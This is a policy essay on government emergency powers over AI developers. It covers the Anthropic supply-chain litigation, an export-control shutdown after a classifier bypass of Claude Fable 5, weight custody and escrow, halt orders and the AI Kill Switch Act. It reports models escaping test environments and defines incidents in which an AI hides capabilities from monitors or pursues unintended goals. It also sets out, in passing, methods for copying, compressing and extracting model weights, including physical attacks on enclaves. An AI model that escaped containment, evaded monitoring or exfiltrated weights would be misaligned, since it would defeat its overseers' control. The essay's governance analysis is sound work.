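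The outcomes differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Kappler (2026), in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, even without a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor counts as a risk if it is able and willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Kappler works for a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the warning is the judge's own. If ordinary hard bargaining could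 trigger an AI emergency law, officials would have a lawful way to punish companies for it.

The government argues that the two designations are separate actions, so Lin's ruling does not undo the one under section 4713, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals panel delayed the effect of its decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

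The judges disagree about Hegseth's motive, but the harm to Anthropic would have been much the same whether he was sincere or vindictive. On 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, Lin blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies in wartime. If other courts think this way, an official can inflict large financial losses on a company for months before any judge decides whether the order was lawful.

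### The export-control letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Three days later the government received a report that Amazon's researchers had found a way round those safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive had taken the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies some of its computing power, and competes with it.

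At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company shut off both models for everyone.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, a partner that both sides trusted had shown a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly turned to export controls. Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports some of this concern. It states that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any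 other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities through Fable 5, and someone had got past part of them within three days. A cautious official could reasonably have feared that a worse bypass would follow.

Anthropic answered that the bypass had exposed very little. Amazon's method had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block a lot of security work that was probably harmless, and it said the bypass had unlocked only work of that kind.

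These are the company's own tests, and outsiders can't check them against the government's evidence because officials have not published the letter or a technical finding. Even if the results are right, they show only what one bypass could do and don't measure how long the safeguards would survive a determined attacker. But the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the government could not have let Fable 5 run for a few more days while Anthropic fixed the flaw.

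The way the order ended is consistent with either explanation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more innocent requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. An official who only wanted the flaw fixed would have behaved this way. But the deal covered more than the flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

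Anthropic's published commitments include giving the government early access to powerful new models, staff to work alongside government testers, a significant allocation of computing power for testing and research, and its threat intelligence reports before publication. Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. A government sincerely worried about cyberattacks would want all of them, but they also give the government information and some use of the models, which the order itself did not.

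The administration's hostility to Anthropic is the main reason to suspect that more than caution motivated the order. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Rasser says an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, but his criticism of the process does not depend on that conclusion. Nobody has produced direct evidence that Commerce officials acted in bad faith.

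The order's legality is also uncertain. Commerce most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a licence at once without public consultation. Rozenshtein finds this at least plausible, and his opinion is somewhat more credible because he filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the supply chain case. But the model weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a foreigner types a question to Claude, so it isn't clear that anything is exported. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada and told the court that losing the models was eroding its viability.

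### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

The letter restricted only foreign nationals' use of the two models. To comply without cutting off Americans, Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship, which it had no reliable way to check. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreigners living in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, which was too little time to build a checking system. Serving any user it couldn't identify as American risked a violation, so it cut off everyone.

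An order therefore shuts out everyone whom the company can't quickly show to be outside the banned group. If 5% of a developer's customers belong to that group and the developer can't tell which ones, it has to cut off all its customers. An official who wants to do damage can choose a group that the company can't identify and set a short deadline, and a judge who looks only at the order's text will see a limited restriction.

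Companies can prepare for such orders, but preparation has drawbacks. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. With that data, Anthropic might shut out fewer people under a similar order, but it might also hold a record of its users' nationalities that some officials would want.

### Limiting the side effects

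One reply to the objection is that a law should limit the effects of an order as well as its type. The law could require the government to estimate how many customers an order will cut off, give the company enough time to comply narrowly, and end the order automatically if its effects go far beyond the stated target. Rasser proposes a similar system of graduated responses, in which a narrow bypass leads to a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat leads to an emergency order. A government agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published its reasons within 30 days.

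Such rules would probably have shortened or prevented the June shutdown. They would limit punishment, since an official could no longer take a whole product offline with an order aimed at a few of its users, and the smaller threat would give the official less leverage. They would do much less against a halt order, because lost training time is the intended effect of that order.

Rules that end an order when its effects are too wide also give companies a bad incentive. A developer that dislikes an order can comply in the most disruptive way possible and blame the government. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this in June. To work, such a rule would have to measure the effects against what a reasonably prepared company could have done, and officials and companies would argue about that in every case.

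### Treating comparable models alike

A law could prevent officials from singling out one company for punishment by requiring any order to cover every model with the same dangerous ability, unless the government gives a written reason for treating them differently. To hurt one developer, an official would then have to hurt several, perhaps including some that support the government, and the companies would have a common reason to resist. In the halt example, the official's net gain is only 5, so a fairly small rise in opposition would prevent the order.

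This rule needs a way to decide which models are comparable. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a scale for scoring bypasses of safeguards. The score depends partly on how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, allow. On Anthropic's test results, the June bypass would score low, and the rule would have required the government to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or leave Fable 5 alone. But Anthropic helped write the scale after the dispute, so the government might reasonably want its own.

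Such a rule is hardest to apply to the most capable model, because no other model is comparable. Officials in June could have compared Fable 5's bypass with other models' ordinary abilities, as Anthropic did, or pointed to the underlying Mythos abilities, which no competitor had. An official can nearly always choose a category with only one member. The leading developer's model is also the most likely to be dangerous, so a law can't simply forbid orders that apply to a single company.

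A like-treatment rule raises the same difficulty when companies differ in their conduct. In the supply chain case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque models, and Judge Lin found that only a claimed lack of trust set the company apart. The D.C. Circuit judges thought Anthropic's refusals and the argument over the military operation were real differences. The rule would have helped Anthropic in Lin's court but probably not in the D.C. Circuit.

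Some evidence suggests that the government did treat rivals alike. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. But this was a request about an unreleased model, whereas Anthropic received a binding order about one that customers were already using. The request may reflect an even-handed concern about hacking. It may also show that punishing one developer gives officials leverage over the others. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the government's review of new models can be when developers know that export controls may follow.

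### Paying for wrongful orders

If the state must compensate a company for the harm a wrongful order causes, the order punishes the company less, and the threat of such an order puts less pressure on it. The size of both effects depends on how likely the company is to win its claim.

Suppose an order would cost a company 100, and the company could prove enough of its losses in court to recover 60 if the order was wrongful. With an even chance of proving that it was, the company's expected loss is 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 70, so it would concede up to 70 to avoid the order. Without compensation, it would concede up to 100. But narrow orders are easier to defend in court. If the company has only a 10% chance of winning, its expected loss is 94, and compensation barely reduces the pressure to concede. Compensating companies for every order, wrongful or not, would cut the loss to 40. It would also mean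 paying a reckless company for an emergency it had caused, and a government that expected to pay billions might hesitate to act in a real emergency.

Compensation would not repair all of the damage. Judge Lin held that legal remedies such as damages were inadequate for Anthropic because the measures would continue to discourage others from speaking. Employees of other AI companies and trade associations told her that they feared similar treatment. Paying Anthropic later would not reduce that fear, and it would not help customers such as Legion unless the law also covered them. Taxpayers would fund the payment, so the official who signed the order would lose nothing personally, although a large and well-publicised payout might do some political harm.

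Companies that settle may get no compensation. Anthropic made its commitments and got its models back without asking a court to decide whether the letter was lawful, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating than by suing. A law could require the government to publish every concession it receives while an order is in force, and bar concessions unrelated to the stated danger. That would reduce the government's leverage from orders, but it would not address a request like the one to OpenAI, because there was no order for a court to review, compare with the treatment of rivals, or declare wrongful.

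## Custody of model weights

Of the three remedies in the proposal, custody comes closest to giving an official a usable model, because a state with the weights and enough chips can run the model itself. How narrow the power is depends on how the law defines "custody". The word could cover both an order not to delete the weights and an order to deliver them to a government data centre.

### Four powers with one name

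The mildest form is an order to preserve the weights in place. The developer must keep a stated version of the model unchanged so that investigators can later work out why it behaved as it did. The developer can still run and copy the model and train new versions from it. At the start, it gives the state a hash of the file rather than the weights themselves. The hash is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if even one weight changes. Only the threat of a penalty stops the developer from deleting the file. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House, includes a duty to preserve weights.

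Under sealed storage at the developer, the weights stay on the company's premises, but the company can no longer use them. Its staff encrypt the weights, and the company and the state each keep one part of the key, so neither can decrypt them alone. The staff could still destroy the disks or copy the encrypted weights, but the copy would be useless to them without the state's part of the key.

In escrow, a third party rather than the company stores the encrypted weights. The third party might be a university or a commercial vault. Several people hold parts of the key, and a fixed number of them must cooperate to decrypt the weights. The third party can copy or destroy the encrypted file but can't read it.

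A transfer to a state facility moves the weights to machines that the government runs. If the weights are readable, officials can do everything with them that the developer could. If they are encrypted and the government lacks the key, the government only stores them, and the arrangement is a form of escrow.

| Form of custody | Who can run the model | Who can copy it | Who can alter it | Who can delete it |
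|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation in place | Developer | Developer | Developer, lawfully only in a separate copy | Developer, but unlawfully |
| Sealed storage at the developer | Developer and state together | Developer, in encrypted form only | Developer and state together | Developer, by destroying the disks |
| Escrow with split keys | Enough key holders together, with the stored file | Third party, in encrypted form only | Enough key holders together | Third party |
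| Transfer in readable form | State | State | State | State |

The table assumes that no other copies exist, which is rarely true.

The power to alter a model would be especially useful to an abusive government, because many of a model's refusals are trained into its weights. In jhallard's thought experiment, the Pentagon obtains Anthropic's latest model, finds that it still refuses some requests, and has to force the company to train a new version. A government that held the weights might not need the company's help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND and the security company Irregular, reports that retraining on relatively few examples can remove such safeguards while leaving the model's abilities intact.

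Custody keeps the prize small only if a technical barrier stops the custodian from using the model, with a legal ban as a second line of defence. Suppose a statute instead transferred readable weights to the state and only banned their use. In the earlier worked example, seizing a company was worth 100 units to an official, and an easily defended narrow order was worth issuing for any prize above about 11. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 units come from using the model. Even if discovery wiped out the whole gain, the ban would deter the official only if the chance of discovery were above 78%, because 50 × 0.22 = 11. The real chance is probably much lower, because officials can run a model inside a classified building without anyone outside noticing. An official who has lied about the emergency may also ignore the ban.

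### Why holding one copy proves little

A model with one trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. This size is realistic: Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second could transfer the whole model in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A developer that hears an order is coming could therefore have a spare copy elsewhere within a quarter of an hour, and so could an official who receives the weights for safekeeping.

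Compressing the weights first would let someone send much less than a terabyte. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a public model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. This damaged the model, so they repaired it with further training on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A model made of random numbers did no better than guessing after the same extra training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. At that rate, the trillion-weight model would shrink to 144 gigabytes and cross the link in under two minutes. This is an extrapolation from a much smaller model, although Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily.

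Developers can slow down copying by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI companies from the most capable governments, would build the limit into hardware so that it holds even if an intruder gets past every other defence. At a limit of about 250,000 bits a second, one terabyte would take a year to leak out, but an intruder who could compress the file to 144 gigabytes would finish in under two months. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and under the draft, companies would move large files on encrypted drives.

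### Finding every copy

A commercial model is stored in many places. The developer has checkpoints from training, backups, and smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people have access to a large model's weights because so many teams help make it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run other companies' models for customers, so their data centres may hold copies.

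An order addressed only to the developer could miss copies of the weights held by cloud companies. The Cairo Review suggests that control over the release of models may come to depend on cloud companies as well as developers and governments. A custody law would have to bind the cloud companies directly, and officials would have to keep in mind that these companies have their own interests, as Amazon did in the Fable 5 dispute.

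Inspectors can check the copies of a model's weights that a company admits to having, but they can't prove that nobody has another. Ruling out other copies is easier if the weights never spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations throughout training and use, with security that another party can verify. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff cannot reach them directly. A state could seal such a model with some confidence, but if many engineers have already handled the weights, it has to trust the company's word. Custody is pointless once a developer has published the weights, because the developer then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How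 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Watermarks can help trace a leaked copy. The developer makes slight changes to the weights that identify a particular copy and can later look for the same pattern in a suspect file. Brown and colleagues compared watermarks with two other defences, making weights harder to compress and making them harder for an intruder to locate, and judged watermarks the most promising because they are cheap and reasonably robust. If the copy in custody had its own watermark, investigators could trace a leak to the custodian. But they would need to examine the leaked file, so a watermark wouldn't expose an agency that secretly ran the model on its own machines.

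Each additional copy is also another target for thieves. If each site has a 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one is robbed is about 4% for two independent sites and nearly 10% for five. The 2% figure is invented, and there is little evidence on which to base a real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but victims may have reasons not to disclose thefts.

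Model weights might be safer in government storage than in a company's, but only if the company gives up its own copies, which would shut down its product. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out foreign spies, and they think the government may have to help. This is a fair argument for state storage, but a duplicate held by the government leaves the company's copy as exposed as before and creates a second target.

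The SL5 draft assumes a foreign adversary with up to 1,000 experts and a billion dollars to spend. The developer's own government may have comparable resources, and it can search buildings, compel suppliers and give orders to the people who do the vetting. The more a company relies on the state to protect its weights from foreign spies, the less that protection works against the state itself.

### Splitting a key among five people

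Encrypting the weights helps because a key is much easier to guard than a terabyte of data and can be split among several people. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each of five people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so any three people can work out the curve and find the 7. Two people can't, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both of their points. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

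Suppose the five holders are the developer, a court officer, an independent auditor, the Commerce Department and the Defense Department, and any three can unlock the weights. The president can direct both departments and so needs only one more holder. If the developer refuses, the president can still persuade or frighten the court officer or the auditor. The developer can't secretly restart a sealed model without help from two others. The protection against the president depends on how many holders can safely refuse. If a third executive agency replaced the auditor, the president could unlock the weights without outside help, even though there would still be five holders.

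The legislature could require more shares.

| Shares needed to unlock | Outsiders the executive must win over | Refusals or lost shares that lock the file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring more shares makes misuse harder but also makes it easier for one or two people to block a legitimate request. If all five shares are required, the developer has a veto, which is a poor arrangement when its managers may have caused the emergency. Requiring four of five seems a reasonable compromise for weights that investigators are unlikely to need urgently. Thiergart and colleagues already want at least two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on a company's own weights, and the federal guidance they build on suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

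Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects the weights only until someone decrypts them. When enough holders combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer has the whole key. That person can decrypt the weights and copy them in 13 minutes, after which the holders can't protect them by refusing further requests.

Companies that store cryptocurrency solve a similar problem with threshold signing, in which several parties jointly approve a transaction without ever putting the key together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, describes it as the most widely deployed technique of its type in blockchains. Signing takes very little computation compared with running an AI model. Several parties could in principle run an entire model this way, each holding only fragments of the data, but according to the survey this is several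 orders of magnitude less efficient than running the model in protected hardware. It also depends on the parties not colluding.

### Letting a model run without letting anyone copy it

Protected hardware is the more practical way to close this gap. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor, called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. The weights must be readable while the model runs, but they are decrypted only inside the enclave. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the program that is running. A key server checks the certificate and sends the decryption key only if the program is on an approved list.

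A custody order could use this system by controlling the list of programs the enclave may run. If the list is empty, the weights stay in storage. The key holders could add one agreed safety test, and the enclave would run it without showing anyone the weights. The key holders would never have to assemble the key on a computer that one of them controls.

Companies already sell some of the technology for storing and running a model without being able to read its weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that runs AI models in enclaves the cloud operator can't read. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a design that lets a developer keep exclusive control of its weights while the model runs on a customer's premises. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator of the machines can switch them off or refuse to start the model, but can't read the weights or the keys.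 If the state were the operator, it could store a model and run it for approved purposes without being able to copy it, but it could also cut off anyone who relied on the model.

A government and an AI company have tried joint control on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model, the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions, and the nonprofit OpenMined built the system. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and a secure enclave certified that it ran only code that both had accepted. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions as stand-ins for secret material. Beers and Toner think the remaining work for frontier models is engineering, not basic research. But both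 sides wanted the trial to succeed, whereas in an emergency they might distrust each other, and one of them would physically hold the machines.

Enclaves are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a small device between a computer's processor and its memory to capture data. With some of these keys, an attacker can also defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI models without an enclave. NVIDIA says its design does not cover physical attacks. A thief would first have to get into a guarded data centre, but a state that keeps the machines in its own building has all the time and access it needs. With today's chips, an enclave in a government facility is therefore weak protection against that government. It would be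 better for the developer or a third party to hold the sealed machines, provided the state can inspect them.

Enclaves also involve the hardware maker, which a custody law could easily overlook. Gekker and colleagues point out that in current systems the hardware maker manages the underlying keys by default. A government that couldn't get enough of the five holders to cooperate might pressure the chip company, and so might a developer with a large order to place. A mathematical proof of which model produced an answer doesn't rely on hardware in this way, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that producing one slows a model down by several orders of magnitude.

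An official who can't copy the weights may still be able to copy much of what the model does through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training a second model to imitate its answers. Gekker and colleagues regard distillation as an open problem even for the best hardware they can imagine. A custody law should therefore limit the number and type of questions the state may ask the model.

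The better hardware is a proposed "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant box that would hold the weights, do all the computing inside, and let out only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. Companies that work on tamper resistance estimate that protection against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Irregular sells security services to AI developers and could profit from such projects, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay.

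Another approach is to make sure that nobody ever has the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into consecutive blocks of layers and gives them to different participants. Every so often, one participant multiplies its outgoing weights by a random matrix and its neighbour multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse, so the changes cancel out and the model gives the same answers. A block saved last week then no longer fits a block from today. An attacker who tries to join mismatched blocks by further training needs at least 60% of the text it would take to train the model from scratch.

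A developer and a state could each hold half of a model in this way, and neither could run it without the other. But the method assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers, while a state might be able to order every participant to hand over its block at once. The tests used models of about half a billion and one billion weights. The developer of an existing model has also already held all of its weights in one place.

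| Technique | How far it has got | Main gap for custody |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Commercial use for cryptocurrency | No protection once someone assembles the key and decrypts the weights |
| Enclaves | Commercial AI services; joint trial on GPT-2 | Physical attacks by whoever has the machines |
| Isolated sites with limits on outgoing data | Draft standard, with a target of 2028 or 2029 | Current chips lack some of the required features |
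| Divided models | Tests on models of up to about a billion weights | A state could compel every participant |
| Secure weight module | Proposal | Probably years from production; imitation through answers |

A developer can already preserve weights in place or keep them in sealed storage, and neither arrangement gives the state much it could misuse. Escrow is also possible if the weights stay locked. Current technology can only partly prevent a custodian from copying a frontier model while running it, and protection is weakest on the state's own premises. A law passed today should therefore not let the state receive readable weights on the promise that better hardware will arrive.

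### What the developer can still do

A company whose model has been sealed still has its data, training code and staff, and could train a replacement. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but there may be cheaper ways. The company could resume training from an old checkpoint that the order missed, or train a new model on answers it had saved from the sealed one. jhallard writes that even people inside the labs often can't explain why a training run went unusually well or badly, so a repeat might not produce an equally good model. Custody of a dangerous model only delays its replacement, perhaps by months, unless the state also stops the company from training one.

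If the state seals every copy of a model's weights, the product disappears for customers, as Fable 5 did in June. Sealing only a duplicate preserves evidence and protects against deletion without interrupting service, but anyone using the model to attack hospitals can continue the attack.

Enclaves could eventually allow something in between. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay, puts the chance at about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027. If a developer already ran its model that way, a custody order could freeze the approved list. The model would keep answering customers, but the developer could not change it or take a copy out, and the state would never receive it.

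Because a machine needs the key again each time it restarts, an official who controlled the key server could gradually shut the service down by ignoring requests. To prevent this, the law could make continued service the default and require the key holders to act together to stop it.

### Non-use, return and destruction

A legal ban on use should be specific, since officials may otherwise argue that testing or "evaluation" is not use. It should forbid the custodian from running the model outside the tests named in the order, retraining it, collecting its answers to train another model, or passing the weights to another agency. Whether a government should ever be able to use a sealed model to defend the country in a real emergency is a separate question.

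A custody law also needs a way to detect when the custodian breaks the rules. An enclave system can record each release of the key, and the law could require the custodian to send those records to a court and to the developer. The FRONTIER Act text from the Office of Rep. Trahan already counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, as a "critical safety incident". A custody law could apply the same definition to the custodian's staff.

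At the end of the order, the custodian has to return the weights or destroy them. Returning them means little if the company kept its own copies. If it didn't, it can check that the weights are unchanged by comparing the returned file's hash with the one recorded at the start. Delay matters more, because if jhallard is right that a model stops being frontier within a quarter, a model whose only copy is returned after six months will have lost most of its commercial value. The order should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a court extends it.

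A custodian can't easily prove that it has destroyed unencrypted weights, because it could delete one copy in front of witnesses and keep another. Encryption makes destruction much easier to prove. If any three of five key shares can unlock the weights and three holders destroy theirs, the remaining two can't recover the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless. A holder might secretly keep a duplicate share, but recovering the key would still take three shares. Destroying shares doesn't help if someone has already decrypted the weights outside an enclave.

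Destroying the weights too early could also protect a dishonest official, because a developer that challenges the order in court may need the sealed model to show that it was never dangerous. The custodian should therefore keep the file and the shares until the case is over.

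## Stopping a training run

A company can still train a replacement after the state seals its model weights, so the proposal also includes a halt order, which requires the company to stop a specified training run but leaves it otherwise free to operate. Because the state receives nothing, not even a locked copy of a model, officials would seem to have less reason to abuse this remedy than the others. However, a badly drafted order could stop all of a company's research or fail to stop the dangerous work.

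### Which work has to stop

Developers usually build a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, is a long training run on text and other data that sets the model's initial weights. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts each of a set of tasks, such as fixing a computer program, many times, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt is inference, so this stage alternates between running the model and training it.

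Developers also increasingly use finished models to write code, design experiments and analyse results for the next model. This automated research is mostly inference and many small training runs, none of which looks like a major project.

| Work | What the chips mostly do | Would an order to stop one large run reach it? | Would an order to stop all inference reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One large training job | Yes | No |
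| Reinforcement learning | Inference and training in turn | Yes | In effect, yes |
| Automated research | Inference and many small experiments | No | Mostly |

An order to stop one large training run would let automated research continue, so the company might come out of the halt with better methods and make up much of the lost time. An order to stop all inference would cut off every customer, as the June order against Anthropic did, but let the company keep pretraining a more capable model. A legislature should therefore provide for the two kinds of order separately. If one vague phrase covers both, an official can choose whichever hurts the company more.

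The order must also identify its target. If it names a run, the company can stop that run, load the latest checkpoint and start a new run under another name. Naming the model and everything the company derives from it closes this gap but covers much more work. A size limit, such as a ban on runs above a certain number of operations, is harder to evade by relabelling, but it would also ban harmless runs and would go out of date as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

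### Checkpoints, proof and restarting

A company ordered to stop a training run should keep its checkpoints. Deleting them would destroy evidence for investigators and weeks of work that the company couldn't recover by winning in court. But each checkpoint is a working model, so the order must also state whether the company may run it, train it further or release it. Stopping the run achieves little if the company can still sell an earlier checkpoint that is already dangerous.

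The government also has to decide who should receive the order. The developer can identify the training run and stop it while its other jobs continue, but it may be the party that the government distrusts. A cloud company can cut off the chips without the developer's help, but it usually can't see what they are computing, so it might also stop the service that the developer's customers use. The British amendment that Alex Sobel backed, which would let the government turn off data centres, has a similar problem, because one building may hold the work of many unrelated companies. It seems better to send the order to the developer first and to the cloud company only if the developer refuses.

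Inspectors could often tell from power use and network traffic whether a large pretraining job is still running, without reading any code, because its chips exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers mostly work in small groups. These measurements would not reveal a run that the company had moved to another site. Ruling that out would require searching logs, contracts and perhaps training code, which could give an abusive official access to the company's methods. A law could limit inspectors to physical measurements until they have evidence of cheating.

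The order must also state what the company has to fix, who will check the repair, and when the halt ends if nobody acts. If it leaves these open, an official can keep adding conditions.

### What a halt costs

Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, and each costs the company $2 an hour whether or not it is working. At these invented figures, leaving all the chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $216 million over 45 days. An order that stops only this run would leave far fewer chips idle than one that stops all development, because the company could move many of them to other research as well as to serving customers.

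The delay may cost the developer more than the chips do. If jhallard is right that a model stops being frontier within a quarter, a 45-day halt uses up about half the time the finished model could lead the market. Customers who move to a rival in the meantime may not come back.

The official gets no weights, no revenue and no say over the company's products, only punishment, leverage and whatever inspectors learn.

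A halt may also be popular. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development to pause. The argument for narrow powers assumes that declaring a false emergency hurts an official politically. If halting an AI company wins votes, an official might fake an emergency even when they gain nothing from the order itself. Limiting what the order gives them can't deter this, so deterrence has to come from courts, expiry dates and evidence requirements.

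### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
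- end users' access to the model
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or "use patterns"
- shut down the model

In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of four measures, none of which explicitly covers training. A company could therefore obey an order to withdraw a model while continuing to pretrain its successor.

The Secretary might still try to halt a run. The bill doesn't define "shut down", and it lets the Secretary order "proportionate" action that "may include" the listed steps, so the list is not exhaustive. The Secretary could argue that stopping the successor's training was a proportionate response to an accident. The company could reply that every listed step concerns a model already in use. The bill therefore neither clearly lets the government halt training in a real emergency nor clearly protects companies from a false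 one.

The power to suspend accounts may tempt an abusive official more than any power over training. The company must be able to cut off users whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of another incident, of breaking the law, or merely of violating the company's terms of service. After one genuine incident, an official could try to use this power against a newspaper that relied on the model for its reporting.

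The trigger is also a poor fit for training, because the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. If a half-trained model gives detailed help with a biological weapon during a safety test, the Secretary cannot order anything because nothing has happened outside the test, although this is probably the best moment to stop the run. Requiring a past event makes more sense for a model in use, since it forces the official to point to something that happened.

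Such an event may not be hard to find, because some types of covered incident require no harm. The definition includes an AI system that hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system, and one that pursues a goal its developer and operator did not intend. A coding assistant that switched off a safety restriction to finish its task might qualify. Another type is more demanding, and covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

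The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An official might therefore never need to invent an emergency, and could wait for a minor real one. The bill excludes conduct during structured testing, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers a model that has broken out of a test.

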